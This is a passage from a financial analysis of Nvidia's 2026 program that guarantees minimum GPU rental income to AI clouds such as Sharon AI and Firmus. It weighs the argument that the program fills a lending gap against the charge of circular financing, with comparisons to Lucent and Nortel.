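Those first 30 megawatts probably have little to do with Nvidia's guarantee. The target works out to $13 million to $15 million a year per megawatt, compared with a guaranteed minimum of about $11.3 million. The clusters may belong to customers that signed up separately, such as an unnamed technology company with a $950 million contract and an unnamed AI lab with one for $1.32 billion. They could also include some of the Nvidia capacity, resold at a higher price. In either case, the 40,000 GPUs in the Nvidia deal and the 64,000 in Sharon AI's forecast are not counts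 of chips already running.

Power problems could also cause delays. Manning placed the Nvidia capacity in Melbourne, where NextDC faced a power delay in October. After residents blocked work on power lines for NextDC's M3 site, the local electricity distributor suspended the upgrades and did not expect to resume them before February 2027, according to International Business Times' *NextDC Shares Crash 37% After Melbourne Power Delay* (2026). NextDC cut its forecasts and lost more than a third of its market value in a day.

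Sharon AI leases 50 megawatts at M3, but that lease predates the Nvidia deal, which was for new capacity that may be in another building. Sharon AI said in November that it had power at all 12 sites where it has contracted customers. A general lack of power is therefore unlikely, although a site can have some power without having enough for every planned cluster. The delay would matter to Nvidia's program only if part of the 72 megawatts depends on the suspended work.

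In late August, The Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia had paused some transactions under the program. The Next Web noted that neither Sharon AI nor Firmus had said whether the pause affected its agreement. Sharon AI's contract appears to have survived. In November, the company still counted $4.88 billion from Nvidia, about half of its total contract value, which excludes contracts that are not legally binding.

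Sharon AI also still counted the Nvidia capacity at the guaranteed minimum. The figure would probably be higher if it had already resold a large part of the 40,000 GPUs at $4 an hour, unless it reports resales separately. So the customers Manning was talking to in August may not have signed yet. But Sharon AI has $4.7 billion of contracts with other customers, mostly for five years, which is good evidence that it can find tenants without Nvidia's guarantee.

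### Firmus and the Batam campus

Firmus Technologies is also an Australian AI cloud. Nvidia was already a shareholder when talks on new funding began after Firmus's failed listing. Firmus is taking part in the program with a campus on Batam, an Indonesian island near Singapore. In its July announcement, Nvidia said that Firmus was building the campus to Nvidia's DSX data center design and expected it to grow to 360 megawatts and up to 170,000 GPUs. Co-chief executive Tim Rosenfield said it would help Firmus provide computing power to more customers.

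The campus would use five times as much power as Sharon AI's Nvidia deployment. As with Sharon AI, the number of GPUs is a maximum. Nvidia described a project under construction that would expand over time, and did not say how many chips had been installed. Even at Huang's 2024 price for the B200, 170,000 GPUs would cost $5.1 billion to $6.8 billion, not including networking and buildings.

When the program began, Firmus expected $25 billion to $30 billion of committed customer offtake in the first six years, The Next Web reported. That would be $2.80 to $3.36 per GPU-hour if all 170,000 GPUs were available for the whole six years. But Firmus will surely install them in stages, so it would have fewer hours to sell and would need a higher price to reach the same total. Prices in this range were realistic in the summer of 2026, when Sharon AI was getting more than $4 per GPU-hour for B300s.

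It is harder to judge who would be making the commitments. The $25 billion to $30 billion figure was a forecast rather than a total of signed contracts. It covers six years, the same length as Nvidia's guarantee to Sharon AI, which Sharon AI counts in its own contract totals. Firmus may have included a similar guarantee in its forecast. If so, Nvidia would owe part of that amount only if other customers failed to appear, and the forecast would be weaker evidence of outside demand than it seems.

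Firmus could also account for a large part of Nvidia's exposure. If Nvidia guaranteed it the same minimum price as Sharon AI for all 170,000 GPUs, that guarantee would be worth about $21 billion, and the two companies would together make up more than 70% of the $36 billion that Nvidia reported in July. This is only a guess, because Nvidia may have guaranteed a smaller part of the Batam campus or just its first stage. The total fell by $4 billion between July and October. Sharon AI doesn't seem to be the cause, since it still valued its contract at almost the full original amount in November. The drop could have come from Firmus or from a cloud that Nvidia has not named.

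### The listing Firmus withdrew

Firmus planned to list on the Australian stock exchange in October 2026. It wanted to raise as much as $5.5 billion at a valuation of about $30 billion, according to *Huang* (Dina, 2026), which drew on Bloomberg reporting. Firmus dropped the plan that month after struggling to attract global investors.

One of Australia's largest pension funds stayed out because of the price. Its chief investment officer, John Pearce, found the company's story compelling but said that it "just doesn't have a compelling valuation." Other AI clouds were also having trouble raising money at the time, so it is hard to tell how much of the failure was specific to Firmus.

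Firmus's own forecast helps explain Pearce's objection. A $30 billion valuation is at least as much as all the committed customer revenue that the company expected from its first six years at Batam, and most of that revenue would go to chips, electricity, interest and Nvidia's share before shareholders received anything. Firmus may earn more elsewhere or after the six years, but an investor would still have had to pay in advance for a great deal of growth.

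After the listing failed, Nvidia began discussing investing hundreds of millions of dollars in Firmus, The Information reported, citing people familiar with the talks. The talks were still under way when Dina wrote about them on October 23.

Such an investment would replace less than a fifth of the $5.5 billion, but Firmus could still build a lot with it. With $500 million of equity and loans for 75% of the cost, a common proportion for AI clouds, Firmus could buy $2 billion of hardware. That would pay for 50,000 GPUs at $40,000 each, or fewer after paying for networking and buildings. Firmus could therefore start with a smaller campus and use the income to raise money for the rest, provided that lenders accepted Nvidia's guarantee.

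### What Nvidia's support did for their access to capital

Sharon AI raised money on much better terms after the Nvidia deal. Its listing and earlier convertible notes had brought in $578 million. The June placement alone raised almost three times as much, and the new notes carried 4.75% interest instead of 6%, which saves $8.75 million a year on $700 million of notes. Nvidia's promise probably explains much of the improvement, because it gave a company with hardly any revenue a six-year contract with a customer that has excellent credit.

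Other factors helped too. Oaktree had already co-led the February listing, as Sharon AI (2026) reported in May, so one of the two main investors knew the company well. Convertible notes also tend to carry lower interest when buyers expect the shares to rise. The Nvidia deal itself created much of the need for new money, since Sharon AI had to pay for up to 40,000 GPUs that it would not otherwise have ordered. The guarantee made it easier to raise capital, but Sharon AI also became a much larger and riskier business as a result.

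The more direct test of the program will be whether a bank lends to Sharon AI against the guarantee, and at what rate. At $2.33 per GPU-hour, the guarantee could support a large loan. Suppose that the complete Nvidia deployment costs $3.2 billion, twice the upper estimate for the chips alone, and that Sharon AI borrows three-quarters of it at 8% over five years. It would owe about $600 million a year. The guaranteed $817 million a year would cover that and leave about $217 million for rent, electricity and staff. The cost and loan terms are hypothetical, but the example suggests that the guarantee could come close to supporting the debt even if Sharon AI found no other customers.

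Nvidia was both a shareholder in Firmus and its partner in the program, but Firmus still couldn't sell its shares at the price it wanted. A revenue floor is worth less to shareholders than to lenders. Lenders mainly need their loans repaid, and a guaranteed minimum can achieve that. Shareholders get only what is left after lenders and running costs are paid, so they depend on revenue well above the minimum, which Firmus would have to share with Nvidia.

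The failed listing also matters for the guarantee, which is conditional on the cloud's other financing. If Firmus cannot find enough equity, it may never get the loans, and Nvidia's promise to pay for unused GPUs at Batam would never take effect. By investing in Firmus, Nvidia would supply some of the equity that its guarantee depends on.

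## The case for the program: it closes a gap in lending

Sharon AI and Firmus both needed far more money than their own businesses could support. Nvidia's executives argue that many clouds are in this position despite having plenty of potential customers, because lenders ask for a kind of contract that those customers won't sign. Jensen Huang and Colette Kress made this case in the summer of 2026. Huang has since resigned, and Kress became interim chief executive in November, according to Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*. Participating clouds and the SemiAnalysis team have argued along the same lines. The argument has four steps:

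1. Many startups want to rent GPUs and have the money to do so.
2. Few of them have a credit rating or will sign a contract long enough to satisfy a lender.
3. A cloud must therefore rent its whole site to one large customer, or it cannot borrow enough to build.
4. If Nvidia guarantees a minimum income, the cloud can borrow without the large customer and rent to many smaller ones.

### Customers with money but no long contracts

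Kress mainly cited venture funding as evidence that startups can pay. In August, on Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Kress said that AI companies raised more than $400 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $265 billion in all of 2025, and spend roughly 70% of it on computing. Kress did not separate small startups from giants such as OpenAI, so the total is weak evidence about the customers a new cloud would serve. Together AI is a more useful example. Nvidia had cited it as a company in need of capacity, and it was earning revenue at a rate of more than $1 billion a year. If a company with that much revenue struggles to get GPUs, lack of income is probably not the reason.

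The terms startups accept are better evidence. According to Nishball and colleagues, startups pay more upfront than they want to, rent fewer GPUs than they need, and often agree to start dates far in the future. Customers without money or a real need would not accept these terms.

But the same evidence weakens the claim that a cloud needs one large customer, since advance payments can replace much of its borrowing. Firmus had already financed an 18,000-GPU site in Melbourne with a $10 billion facility led by Blackstone, although a large customer's contract may have supported that deal. So a new cloud can sometimes build without Nvidia's guarantee, but it will tend to serve customers that can pay early or commit for years.

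At a conference in Berlin in October, Huang himself told the heads of AI clouds to get their customers to pay upfront, according to *‘I don’t even need you guys’* (Dina, 2026), which summarizes reporting by The Wall Street Journal. "You're not charging what you should be charging," he reportedly said. Paying upfront works for startups that have just raised a large round, but less well for those that need their cash for salaries, which have the most to gain from the program.

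### How the guarantee replaces the large customer

A guaranteed minimum lets clouds offer shorter contracts to organizations that have cash but not enough capital to buy their own infrastructure, according to Futuriom's *What's Up with NVIDIA's Latest Financial Model?* (2026). Patrizio's *Nvidia's Next Move?* (2026) puts the likely length at one to three years.

Nishball and colleagues show how this could work for a hypothetical cloud that rents out GB300s for a year at a time. In the first year, customers pay $6.75 per GPU-hour and Nvidia guarantees $3.68. If Nvidia takes 40% of the difference, it receives $1.23 and the cloud keeps $5.52. The guaranteed price then falls, averaging $2.36 over six years, close to Sharon AI's $2.33.

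In this model, the project earns an annual return of 25.4%. Without the guarantee, it could earn as much as 40.7%, but Nishball and colleagues argue that it would never get built. If no other customers came and Nvidia had to rent all the capacity, the return would be about zero or slightly negative. The cloud could still repay its loan, which is why a bank would agree to lend.

Banks check this by assuming the worst case, in which the guarantee is the cloud's only income. They want the cash left after running costs to be at least 1.3 times the loan payments, especially in the early years. Sharon AI's contract could plausibly meet that standard. Suppose again that its Nvidia deployment costs $3.2 billion, and that running it costs $150 million a year. The guaranteed $817 million would leave $667 million, enough for loan payments of about $513 million a year. At 8% interest over six years,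 those payments would repay a loan of about $2.4 billion. That is 74% of the deployment's cost, within the usual range for AI clouds. If the loan had to be repaid in five years, the same payments would cover only about $2 billion, so the unusual length of Nvidia's guarantee matters as well as its price.

Kress described the guarantee as covering only part of a site, which suggests that startups would use the rest. But Sharon AI's guarantee appears to cover all 40,000 GPUs, so startups depend on Sharon AI reselling that capacity. The low guaranteed price encourages it to do so.

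Nishball and colleagues write that the cloud may choose any customer and any contract length. They say that renting everything to one customer for six years would violate the spirit of the program, but they do not mention a rule against it. Firmus intends to rent its Batam campus to startups, businesses and inference providers for varying periods. The guarantee makes such varied rentals easier to finance.

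The best evidence that lenders will accept Nvidia's promise is Lambda's investment-grade loan, which was reportedly backed by a contract with Nvidia from before the program. But that contract was an ordinary rental, and lenders may be less comfortable with a guarantee that applies only when a cloud lacks other customers.

### Whether lenders are too cautious

The argument depends most on an assumption not stated in any of its four steps: that lenders refuse these loans because they don't understand the market. If lenders are wrong about the risk, Nvidia can guarantee the loans at little cost, and the clouds, the startups and Nvidia all benefit. But the guarantee moves the risk to Nvidia without reducing it if lenders are right that short-term customers may leave or pay much less by 2030.

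Nishball and colleagues argue that the program closes a gap in lending. They write that most banks know little about what AI clusters cost to run or who will want to use them, and "hide behind the shield" of a customer with a strong credit rating. In their view, the guarantee gives banks time to learn. Banks already lend to makers of petrochemicals and memory chips, which also build expensive plants without knowing what their products will sell for. Nishball and colleagues expect the first loans under the program to cost between the 5.9% that CoreWeave paid with Meta's backing and the 10% it paid without it.

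They also argue that the old approach will run out of guarantors. They forecast more than $7 trillion of AI debt by 2029, too much for the hyperscalers to support with their own contracts. In January 2026 SemiAnalysis compared Nvidia to a central bank, which supplies money when banks will not lend and steps back when they will. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* later made the same comparison. Unlike a central bank, Nvidia sells the goods that the borrowers buy.

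CoreWeave's August loan runs longer than the average customer contract behind it, which is some evidence that lenders are learning, though CoreWeave was the easiest case. The evidence will be stronger if smaller clouds that start with Nvidia's guarantee can later borrow with less support or none. If they still need the same support for their third or fourth site, inexperience will look like a poor explanation for the banks' caution.

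### Outside scrutiny and the size of the risk

Supporters also say that independent lenders examine every project, so Nvidia alone cannot decide to fund a bad one. This is true, but a bank that lends mainly on Nvidia's credit has less reason to ask whether the cloud will attract startups as customers. Nishball and colleagues report that the best lenders also study a cloud's customers and prices, using paid advice from SemiAnalysis.

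Shareholders have a stronger reason to ask, because they earn roughly nothing if the cloud has to rely on the guarantee. Firmus's failed listing could therefore count in the program's favor, since outside investors rejected the price even though the company had Nvidia's support. That check weakens if Nvidia supplies the missing equity itself.

Another argument for the program is that GPUs can serve someone else if a customer fails. Kress said this in August about computing power for the leading AI labs. Nvidia had made a similar point that month about a separate plan, in which six financial firms would raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure. Investors in that plan would accept computing power as collateral, partly because they could lease it to a different customer. In some of the deals, Nvidia would support the value of used hardware, for up to 25% of a project. *Nvidia taps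 Wall Street for $500 billion funding commitment* (Brush, King and Gillespie, 2026) reports that the chief executives of Goldman Sachs and BlackRock, two of the six firms, praised the plan. It was still "subject to execution of the final agreements" when the firms announced it, according to Brookfield's *New Financing Platforms Turn*.

The point applies at least as well to a cloud with many small tenants. If one of fifty tenants leaves, the cloud has to refill only a small part of its site, and many other customers could use GPUs that run many kinds of AI models. This protects the cloud against losing a single customer, but not against a fall in demand across the whole market.

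Nvidia can also easily afford the program. The most it expected to owe under its AI cloud agreements in any one year was $8 billion, less than a third of the $26 billion it returned to shareholders in the three months to July.

The program is only one of several ways Nvidia lends its credit. By July, its guarantees and other commitments to support new data centers came to as much as $164.5 billion, according to an analysis by The Information that Dina reported. The $36 billion of AI cloud agreements is about 22% of that. Investors do react to larger guarantees. When news broke in July that Nvidia might guarantee $250 billion for OpenAI's Ohio site, the annual cost of insuring Nvidia's debt against default roughly doubled, from 0.40% to 0.82%. *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast* (Gerut, 2026) quotes those figures from a note by Bill Birmingham of Rex Financial. The program depends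 on Nvidia's excellent credit, so it would become less useful if Nvidia guaranteed so much that its own credit suffered.

### What Nvidia gains

Nvidia first sells the hardware. Kress put Nvidia's potential revenue at about $25 billion per gigawatt for the Blackwell generation, which implies about $1.8 billion for Sharon AI's 72 megawatts. The revenue share could be worth nearly as much. In the SemiAnalysis example, Nvidia would receive about 18% of the rent over six years with a 40% share. For 40,000 GPUs rented continuously at a little over $4 an hour, that comes to roughly $1.5 billion. Nvidia's actual share may be lower.

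Nvidia has promised Sharon AI up to $4.9 billion, about 2.7 times the estimated value of the hardware sale. The deal makes sense for Nvidia only if it expects to pay a small part of that or has a good use for the GPUs itself.

It is less obvious why Nvidia needed to encourage sales. Kress said in August that customers' forecasts pointed to growth of 100% in the next fiscal year, but that Nvidia had enough supply for only about 70%. If Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, a guarantee mostly changes who gets them.

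Nvidia has good reason to care about that, because hyperscalers provided $49 billion of its $89 billion in data center revenue in the July quarter, and some of them design chips that compete with Nvidia's. This is why Nishball and colleagues name a broader base of buyers as one of the program's aims. Kress described the market beyond the hyperscalers as full of customers "with no interest in designing their own custom silicon." In *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from*, Estrada (2026) interprets the growth of that market as making Nvidia less dependent on the budgets of four or five companies.

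Regional clouds are especially useful to Nvidia. Kress argued that a government may give a local cloud land and power that it would never give a foreign hyperscaler. Nvidia's sales for such national projects, mostly through regional clouds, more than tripled in a year.

The Wall Street Journal's reporting suggests that Nvidia needed other buyers more urgently than its public forecasts implied. According to Dina, Huang told finance staff that big cloud companies planned to use other chips, which left Nvidia committed to buying more chip wafers and memory than it needed. Extra customers would therefore have been valuable, but not necessarily enough to justify every guarantee. About a month after the program began, Huang and Kress started to question the return on some deals, and Huang asked staff for a way to judge whether guarantees to smaller companies were worth their cost.

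So far, the program is too small to reduce Nvidia's dependence on hyperscalers by much. Amazon alone is adding 2 million Nvidia GPUs by mid-2028, almost ten times as many as Sharon AI and Firmus plan to install combined. Some of Nvidia's sales to AI clouds also depend on hyperscalers, which rent from those clouds to supplement their own data centers.

### Earlier guarantees by suppliers

The case would be stronger if similar guarantees had worked before, but the evidence that they have is thin. In *AI labs flock to the Bank of Jensen*, Hoffman (2026) compares Nvidia's support for OpenAI to a parent cosigning a lease and writes of such arrangements, "Usually this goes fine. Occasionally it's catastrophic." Hoffman's corporate examples all went badly. The insurer AIG guaranteed risky mortgage debt before the 2008 financial crisis, and the finance arms of General Electric and General Motors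 nearly brought down their parent companies. Hoffman gives no example of an equipment maker whose guarantees worked.

The closest parallel is an offer by Nvidia's rival AMD. In 2025, according to Nishball and colleagues, AMD offered to rent back GPUs from Amazon, Oracle and several smaller clouds if they bought more of its chips and could not rent out all the capacity. AMD planned to use the GPUs for its own software development. This gives Nvidia a competitive reason to offer similar support, since a cloud that Nvidia turns away might buy from AMD. But AMD's offer is too recent to show how well such guarantees work when GPUs age or the rental market weakens.

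## The case against: Nvidia helps fund demand for its own chips

Critics argue that guarantees like Nvidia's make demand for its chips look stronger than it is. They call such deals circular financing because a supplier's own money or promises help fund purchases of its products. Under the program, Nvidia records its sales when it delivers the hardware, but the guarantees that helped the clouds borrow the money run for years afterward. Those sales therefore partly reflect Nvidia's willingness to provide guarantees, which investors can mistake for demand for more computing power.

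Two well-known investors made this argument in late 2025, before the program existed. Jim Chanos, known for betting against overvalued companies, asked why sellers keep subsidizing buyers if demand for computing is really unlimited. Michael Burry, who bet on the US mortgage crash of 2008, wrote that "almost all customers are funded by their dealers" and that true end demand was "ridiculously small." In October 2026, The Information described Nvidia as "backstopping customers and demand." The venture investor Tunguz makes a milder argument in *NVIDIA's $108b Quarter* (2026). Tunguz thinks Nvidia's growing sales beyond the hyperscalers may be a sign of health, but expects those buyers to need more financing from Nvidia because their finances are weaker.

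Burry's claim is hard to reconcile with the GPU shortage of mid-2026, when startups were paying for whole contracts in advance. Nvidia replies that it cannot make enough chips to meet its customers' forecasts.

That reply makes Chanos's question harder to answer, because a company with too many buyers shouldn't need to guarantee any of them. Nvidia can answer that the buyers exist but can't find lenders. But The Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia had more supply on order than it needed, which suggests it may be supporting demand to sell the excess. Both explanations could be partly true.

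### Following the money through Sharon AI's deal

Sharon AI's first $1.6 billion or so came from outside investors, who bought its shares and convertible notes in June 2026. Nvidia gave it no money at the start. Sharon AI can spend the investors' money, and whatever it borrows later, on Nvidia's hardware. Nvidia keeps about 75% of its revenue after the cost of making its products, so estimated sales of $1.8 billion would give it a gross profit of around $1.35 billion, recorded as the hardware shipped.

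The outcome depends on the rental market. If AI developers rent all the GPUs for more than the guaranteed price, their payments cover Sharon AI's debts and Nvidia collects its share. That money comes from the developers' customers and investors, so the arrangement is not circular unless Nvidia is one of those investors. This is possible, since Nvidia put $17.5 billion into private companies and infrastructure funds in fiscal 2026, and some of those companies develop AI models on Nvidia's chips.

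If nobody rents the GPUs, Nvidia pays Sharon AI an average of $817 million a year, and Sharon AI passes much of that on to the people who financed its purchase of Nvidia's chips. Nvidia would then in effect have paid for its own sale, years after reporting it. The deal is circular to the extent that outside demand falls short. For example, if developers rented 70% of the capacity at or above the guaranteed price, Nvidia would owe about $245 million a year for the other 30%.

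The deal isn't circular yet and may never be, but Nvidia reports the sale the same way whether developers or Nvidia itself ends up paying for the computing power. In the August results, Nvidia attributed growth outside the hyperscalers to "end-demand" from AI companies, businesses and governments, and to hyperscalers that rent from AI clouds. It did not separately report sales that depend on its own guarantees.

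The cloud also includes the guarantee in its contract total, so it is counted as demand a second time. About half of Sharon AI's $9.6 billion of contracts is Nvidia's minimum payment. An analyst who estimated global demand for GPUs by adding up all the AI clouds' contracts would include Nvidia's promise to pay for GPUs that nobody else wants. This seems a more serious problem than any single sale, because investors use contract totals to decide whether to fund the next site.

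Nvidia replies that independent investors judge each project. This is a good reply in Sharon AI's case, because Oaktree and Situational Awareness put their clients' money at risk. But they invested after Nvidia had made its promise, so their decision isn't independent evidence of demand from AI developers.

### How much of Nvidia's revenue could depend on the program

Sharon AI's guarantee is about 2.7 times the value of its hardware purchase. If the same ratio applied to every participant, the $32 billion of AI cloud agreements in October would support about $12 billion of sales. If Nvidia guaranteed only half of each site elsewhere, as Kress's description of the program would allow, the agreements would support closer to $24 billion.

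Nvidia's revenue for fiscal 2027 will be about $424 billion if it meets its forecast for the last quarter. The program would therefore account for roughly 3% to 6% of one year's revenue, and less if the deliveries take longer than a year. Its share of Nvidia's sales to AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses is larger, perhaps 7% to 15%. Those sales were $40.3 billion in the July quarter. Nvidia would also have sold some of these chips to other buyers without the program. On these numbers, the program alone cannot explain Nvidia's growth, so the argument that Nvidia creates its own demand depends mainly on its other deals.

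### The program and Nvidia's other support for customers

Critics often add the program to several other kinds of support that carry different risks. The table separates them, in billions of dollars.

| Type of support | When Nvidia pays | July 26, 2026 | October 25, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI cloud agreements (the program) | If a cloud cannot rent out its GPUs | 36 | 32 |
| Lease guarantees for AI clouds | If a cloud defaults on its data center lease | Up to 3.5 | Up to about 13, with any other guarantees except Ohio |
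| Leases signed for third parties | If nobody takes over the lease | 20 | Unclear |
| Ohio campus guarantee | If OpenAI fails to pay its lease | Up to 105, signed in August | Up to 105 |
| Shares in customers | When it invests | About 100 | – |
| The Information's total | | More than 170 | About 157 to 177 on the same method |

The total in the last row covers the first four rows plus more than $7 billion that Nvidia had invested, or agreed to invest, in AI clouds. It leaves out most of the $100 billion of shares, which are largely in other companies. The Ohio guarantee makes up about 61% of the total, and the tenant there is OpenAI, although The Information described the total as money on the line "for Neoclouds." Without that guarantee, the July total falls to about $66.5 billion, and the program makes up a little over half of that.

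Other totals are defined even more loosely. The Tom's Hardware headline *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* calls the whole sum guarantees, although more than half of it was for supplies that Nvidia buys for its own products. Those purchases are a risk if demand falls, but they don't help anyone buy a GPU.

In the October figures, the AI cloud agreements shrank by $4 billion while the ceiling on guarantees rose from $108.5 billion to $118 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). Up to $105 billion of that was still for construction connected with OpenAI, so the ceiling on all other guarantees had grown from $3.5 billion to about $13 billion. EconoTimes had also reported that Nvidia was considering billions of dollars in credit backing for a data center that the AI cloud Nscale planned for Anthropic.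 A deal like that could explain part of the increase.

Nvidia may also have transferred some of its $20 billion of leases to other companies and guaranteed their rent. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) gives $540 billion as the October total for commitments to suppliers and customers, and its headline gives $390 billion for commitments alone. The $390 billion, the $32 billion of AI cloud agreements and the $118 billion of guarantees add up to exactly $540 billion, so the total doesn't include the leases as a separate item. Nvidia may have counted them under another item. If they became guarantees, Nvidia's support for customers grew less in those three months than the headline figure suggests.

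#### Equity stakes

Nvidia's equity investments fit the charge of circular financing best, because Nvidia pays cash up front. An AI developer can use that money to buy Nvidia's chips or to rent them from a cloud. Parekh explains that for AI clouds, Nvidia's equity investment helps cover the part of a purchase that lenders won't finance, while its guarantees make it easier to borrow the rest. Firmus might receive both an investment and guarantees.

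Gains on Nvidia's stakes in other companies also added $23.7 billion to its profit before tax in the six months to July, about a sixth of the total. Not all of those companies are customers, and Nvidia leaves the gains out of its adjusted earnings. But Nvidia's support can raise a customer's share price, and Nvidia then reports the gain on its stake as profit. These gains seem to have nearly disappeared by October, when earnings per share were only two cents higher than the adjusted figure, compared with 24 cents in July.

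On Nvidia's November 2025 earnings call, Jensen Huang defended the stakes as investments in once-in-a-generation companies. According to VectorShift's summary of the call, he expected extraordinary returns and wanted to extend the reach of CUDA, the software that developers use to program Nvidia's chips. These are reasonable grounds for buying shares in OpenAI or Anthropic, but they don't show how much of the money returns to Nvidia as chip orders.

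#### The Ohio guarantee

The guarantee for the PORTS-Pike campus in Ohio is much larger than the program and works differently. It helps a single customer, OpenAI, make room for Nvidia's hardware by covering land, power and the building, but OpenAI still has to finance the chips. Nvidia expects each generation of its hardware at the site to bring in $150 billion to $200 billion, more than ten times the sales that the program might support at Sharon AI's ratio. With few exceptions, the campus will use only Nvidia's equipment.

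Kress replies that the guarantee is conditional. It applies only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment are under way, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). It also takes effect in phases as buildings become ready, and shrinks as OpenAI pays its rent. These conditions protect Nvidia from paying for a campus that never gets built, but not if OpenAI runs short of money once the campus is operating.

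Kress has acknowledged that some people will call Nvidia's support for the leading AI labs circular, but that remark was not about the cloud program. In November, Kress estimated that those labs would provide about 15% of Nvidia's 2026 data center revenue, EconoTimes reported. If so, most of Nvidia's current sales don't depend on the finances of OpenAI and its closest rivals, although Ohio would increase that dependence.

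### Later payment dates

Nvidia also gives customers credit by letting them pay later. Tunguz points out that the average time customers took to pay rose from 45 days in the April quarter to 60 in the July quarter. The money they owed Nvidia grew by 64%, to $63.1 billion, while revenue grew by 18%. At the July quarter's rate of sales, 15 extra days come to about $16 billion of credit, equal to half the value of the AI cloud agreements in October. Nvidia had already extended this credit, unlike the amount covered by those agreements.

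The evidence that Nvidia offered longer payment terms to prop up weak buyers is thin, although the timing looks suspicious. Nvidia said the longer terms went to "certain investment-grade customers" with large orders spread over several quarters. Sharon AI, which has almost no revenue, would be unlikely to qualify. Sixty days is also less unusual than the jump suggests, since customers were already taking 53 days to pay in October 2025. If payment times kept rising, Tunguz's warning would carry more weight.

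### Lucent and Nortel

Critics often compare Nvidia with Lucent and Nortel, which made equipment for telephone and internet networks. In the late 1990s both companies helped young telecom firms buy their products, mostly by lending them money. Many of those firms went bankrupt in 2001 and 2002, leaving Lucent and Nortel with unpaid loans and fewer customers.

Lucent's deal with Winstar, a wireless internet provider, shows how badly the practice can go. In 1998 Lucent agreed to lend Winstar up to $2 billion, largely to buy Lucent's equipment. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001. A court later found that Lucent had pressed Winstar to buy equipment it didn't yet need so that Lucent could meet its revenue targets, and ordered Lucent to return about $188 million. Separately, Lucent had cut $679 million from its reported revenue for one quarter of 2000, including $199 million for credits its staff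 had offered customers.

The next table compares the scale in billions of dollars. Lucent's figure includes loans it had promised but not yet paid out, and Nortel's is a commonly cited estimate. Nvidia's revenue is the expected total for fiscal 2027.

| Company | Support for customers | Annual revenue | Support as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucent, 2000 | 8.1 | 33.8 | 24% |
| Nortel, 2000 | 3.1 | 30.3 | 10% |
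| Nvidia, AI cloud agreements only | 32 | 424 | 8% |
| Nvidia, AI cloud agreements and guarantees | 150 | 424 | 35% |

Relative to revenue, the program alone is smaller than either company's lending. With the guarantees included, Nvidia's support is larger than Lucent's, although it could come due over up to 20 years and much of it has not taken effect.

The comparison with Lucent fails most clearly on ability to pay. Lucent earned about $1.2 billion in 2000, so its promises to customers equaled almost seven years of profit. Nvidia earned $65.3 billion in the three months to October 2026, and at that rate would earn $150 billion in about seven months. Nvidia's customers also raise most of the money from other lenders, so less of Nvidia's cash is tied up, but it would still have to pay on its guarantees in a slump.

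Another difference is that telecom companies laid far more fiber than anyone was using, whereas GPUs were scarce in 2026. This is the most important difference for now, but it could disappear quickly if clouds build too much. Unused fiber was still useful ten years later, but a GPU loses much of its value by then, so a glut of GPUs would do more lasting damage to their owners.

Nortel is the more worrying precedent, even though it lent less. Its revenue fell by 42% in 2001, to $17.5 billion, and it lost $27.3 billion that year, much of it from writing down the value of companies it had bought. Customers that stopped ordering did more damage than Nortel's $3.1 billion in loans, which cannot account for a collapse on that scale. Nvidia could be hurt in a similar way even without a large loss on its guarantees. The group of buyers that includes AI clouds provided 45% of its data center revenue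 in the July quarter, and many of those buyers would order less if they could no longer get outside financing.

Nvidia rejected the Lucent comparison in a November 2025 memo to analysts, reported by Barron's. It said that it did not rely on vendor financing, in which a seller helps customers pay for its products, to increase its revenue, and that customers paid within 53 days rather than over several years. This was a fair answer to claims that Nvidia was secretly lending to its buyers. It is less convincing now that Nvidia openly offers six-year guarantees to help customers finance its products, even if these purchases are still a small part of its sales. Nobody has shown that Nvidia pushed a cloud to take chips it didn't need, as Lucent did with Winstar.

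### The Bank of England's warning

In late November 2026, the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system, Reuters reported. The Bank's Financial Stability Report called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque," which makes trouble in one area more likely to spread. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank also said share prices still looked "stretched" on some measures and depended on AI delivering the profits investors expected.

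The warning was about AI financing as a whole, and Nvidia's program is only a small part of that, but it fits much of the description. Because many of the program's terms are undisclosed, outsiders would have trouble estimating how much Nvidia, the clouds or their lenders would lose if GPU rents fell. Nvidia could then owe more under its agreements while selling fewer chips and losing money on its shares in customers.

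Parekh reported that shares in the AI clouds CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN fell by 15% to 20% in one week in October and that the yield on CoreWeave's bonds rose above 15%, from about 10% earlier in the year. That same week, Huang told CNBC that demand for AI clouds was "off the charts," Dina reported. AI developers can be desperate for GPUs even while investors doubt that the clouds will make money from them. But when borrowing becomes this expensive, new construction depends more on Nvidia's promises, and Nvidia's sales become a poorer guide to what others are willing to finance.

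Kress said in November that Nvidia would remain selective about future support, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). Nvidia had made no payments under its guarantees by October 25. That is encouraging but weak evidence so far, because Nvidia doesn't expect the first part of the Ohio guarantee to take effect until fiscal 2029, and its July schedule for the AI cloud agreements had no payments due before fiscal 2028.

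## The objection that Nvidia gains control over its customers

Nvidia may have to pay for a cloud's unrented GPUs, so it has an interest in who rents them. On August 27, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia had told some clouds which customers they could serve, and that it had since paused some deals under the program. Critics worry that a cloud that accepts Nvidia's guarantee lets a supplier it already depends on make some of its business decisions, and that Nvidia could use this influence against rival chipmakers.

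### The pause reported in August

The Journal relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. Sophia, who summarized the article for Reuters, wrote that Nvidia had stepped back from the program the week before and might revamp it or fold it into another one. In the program's early weeks, Nvidia had told some clouds that they could rent out the chips only to customers it approved. It had also signaled that it would rather see several smaller AI firms share the capacity than one large customer take it.

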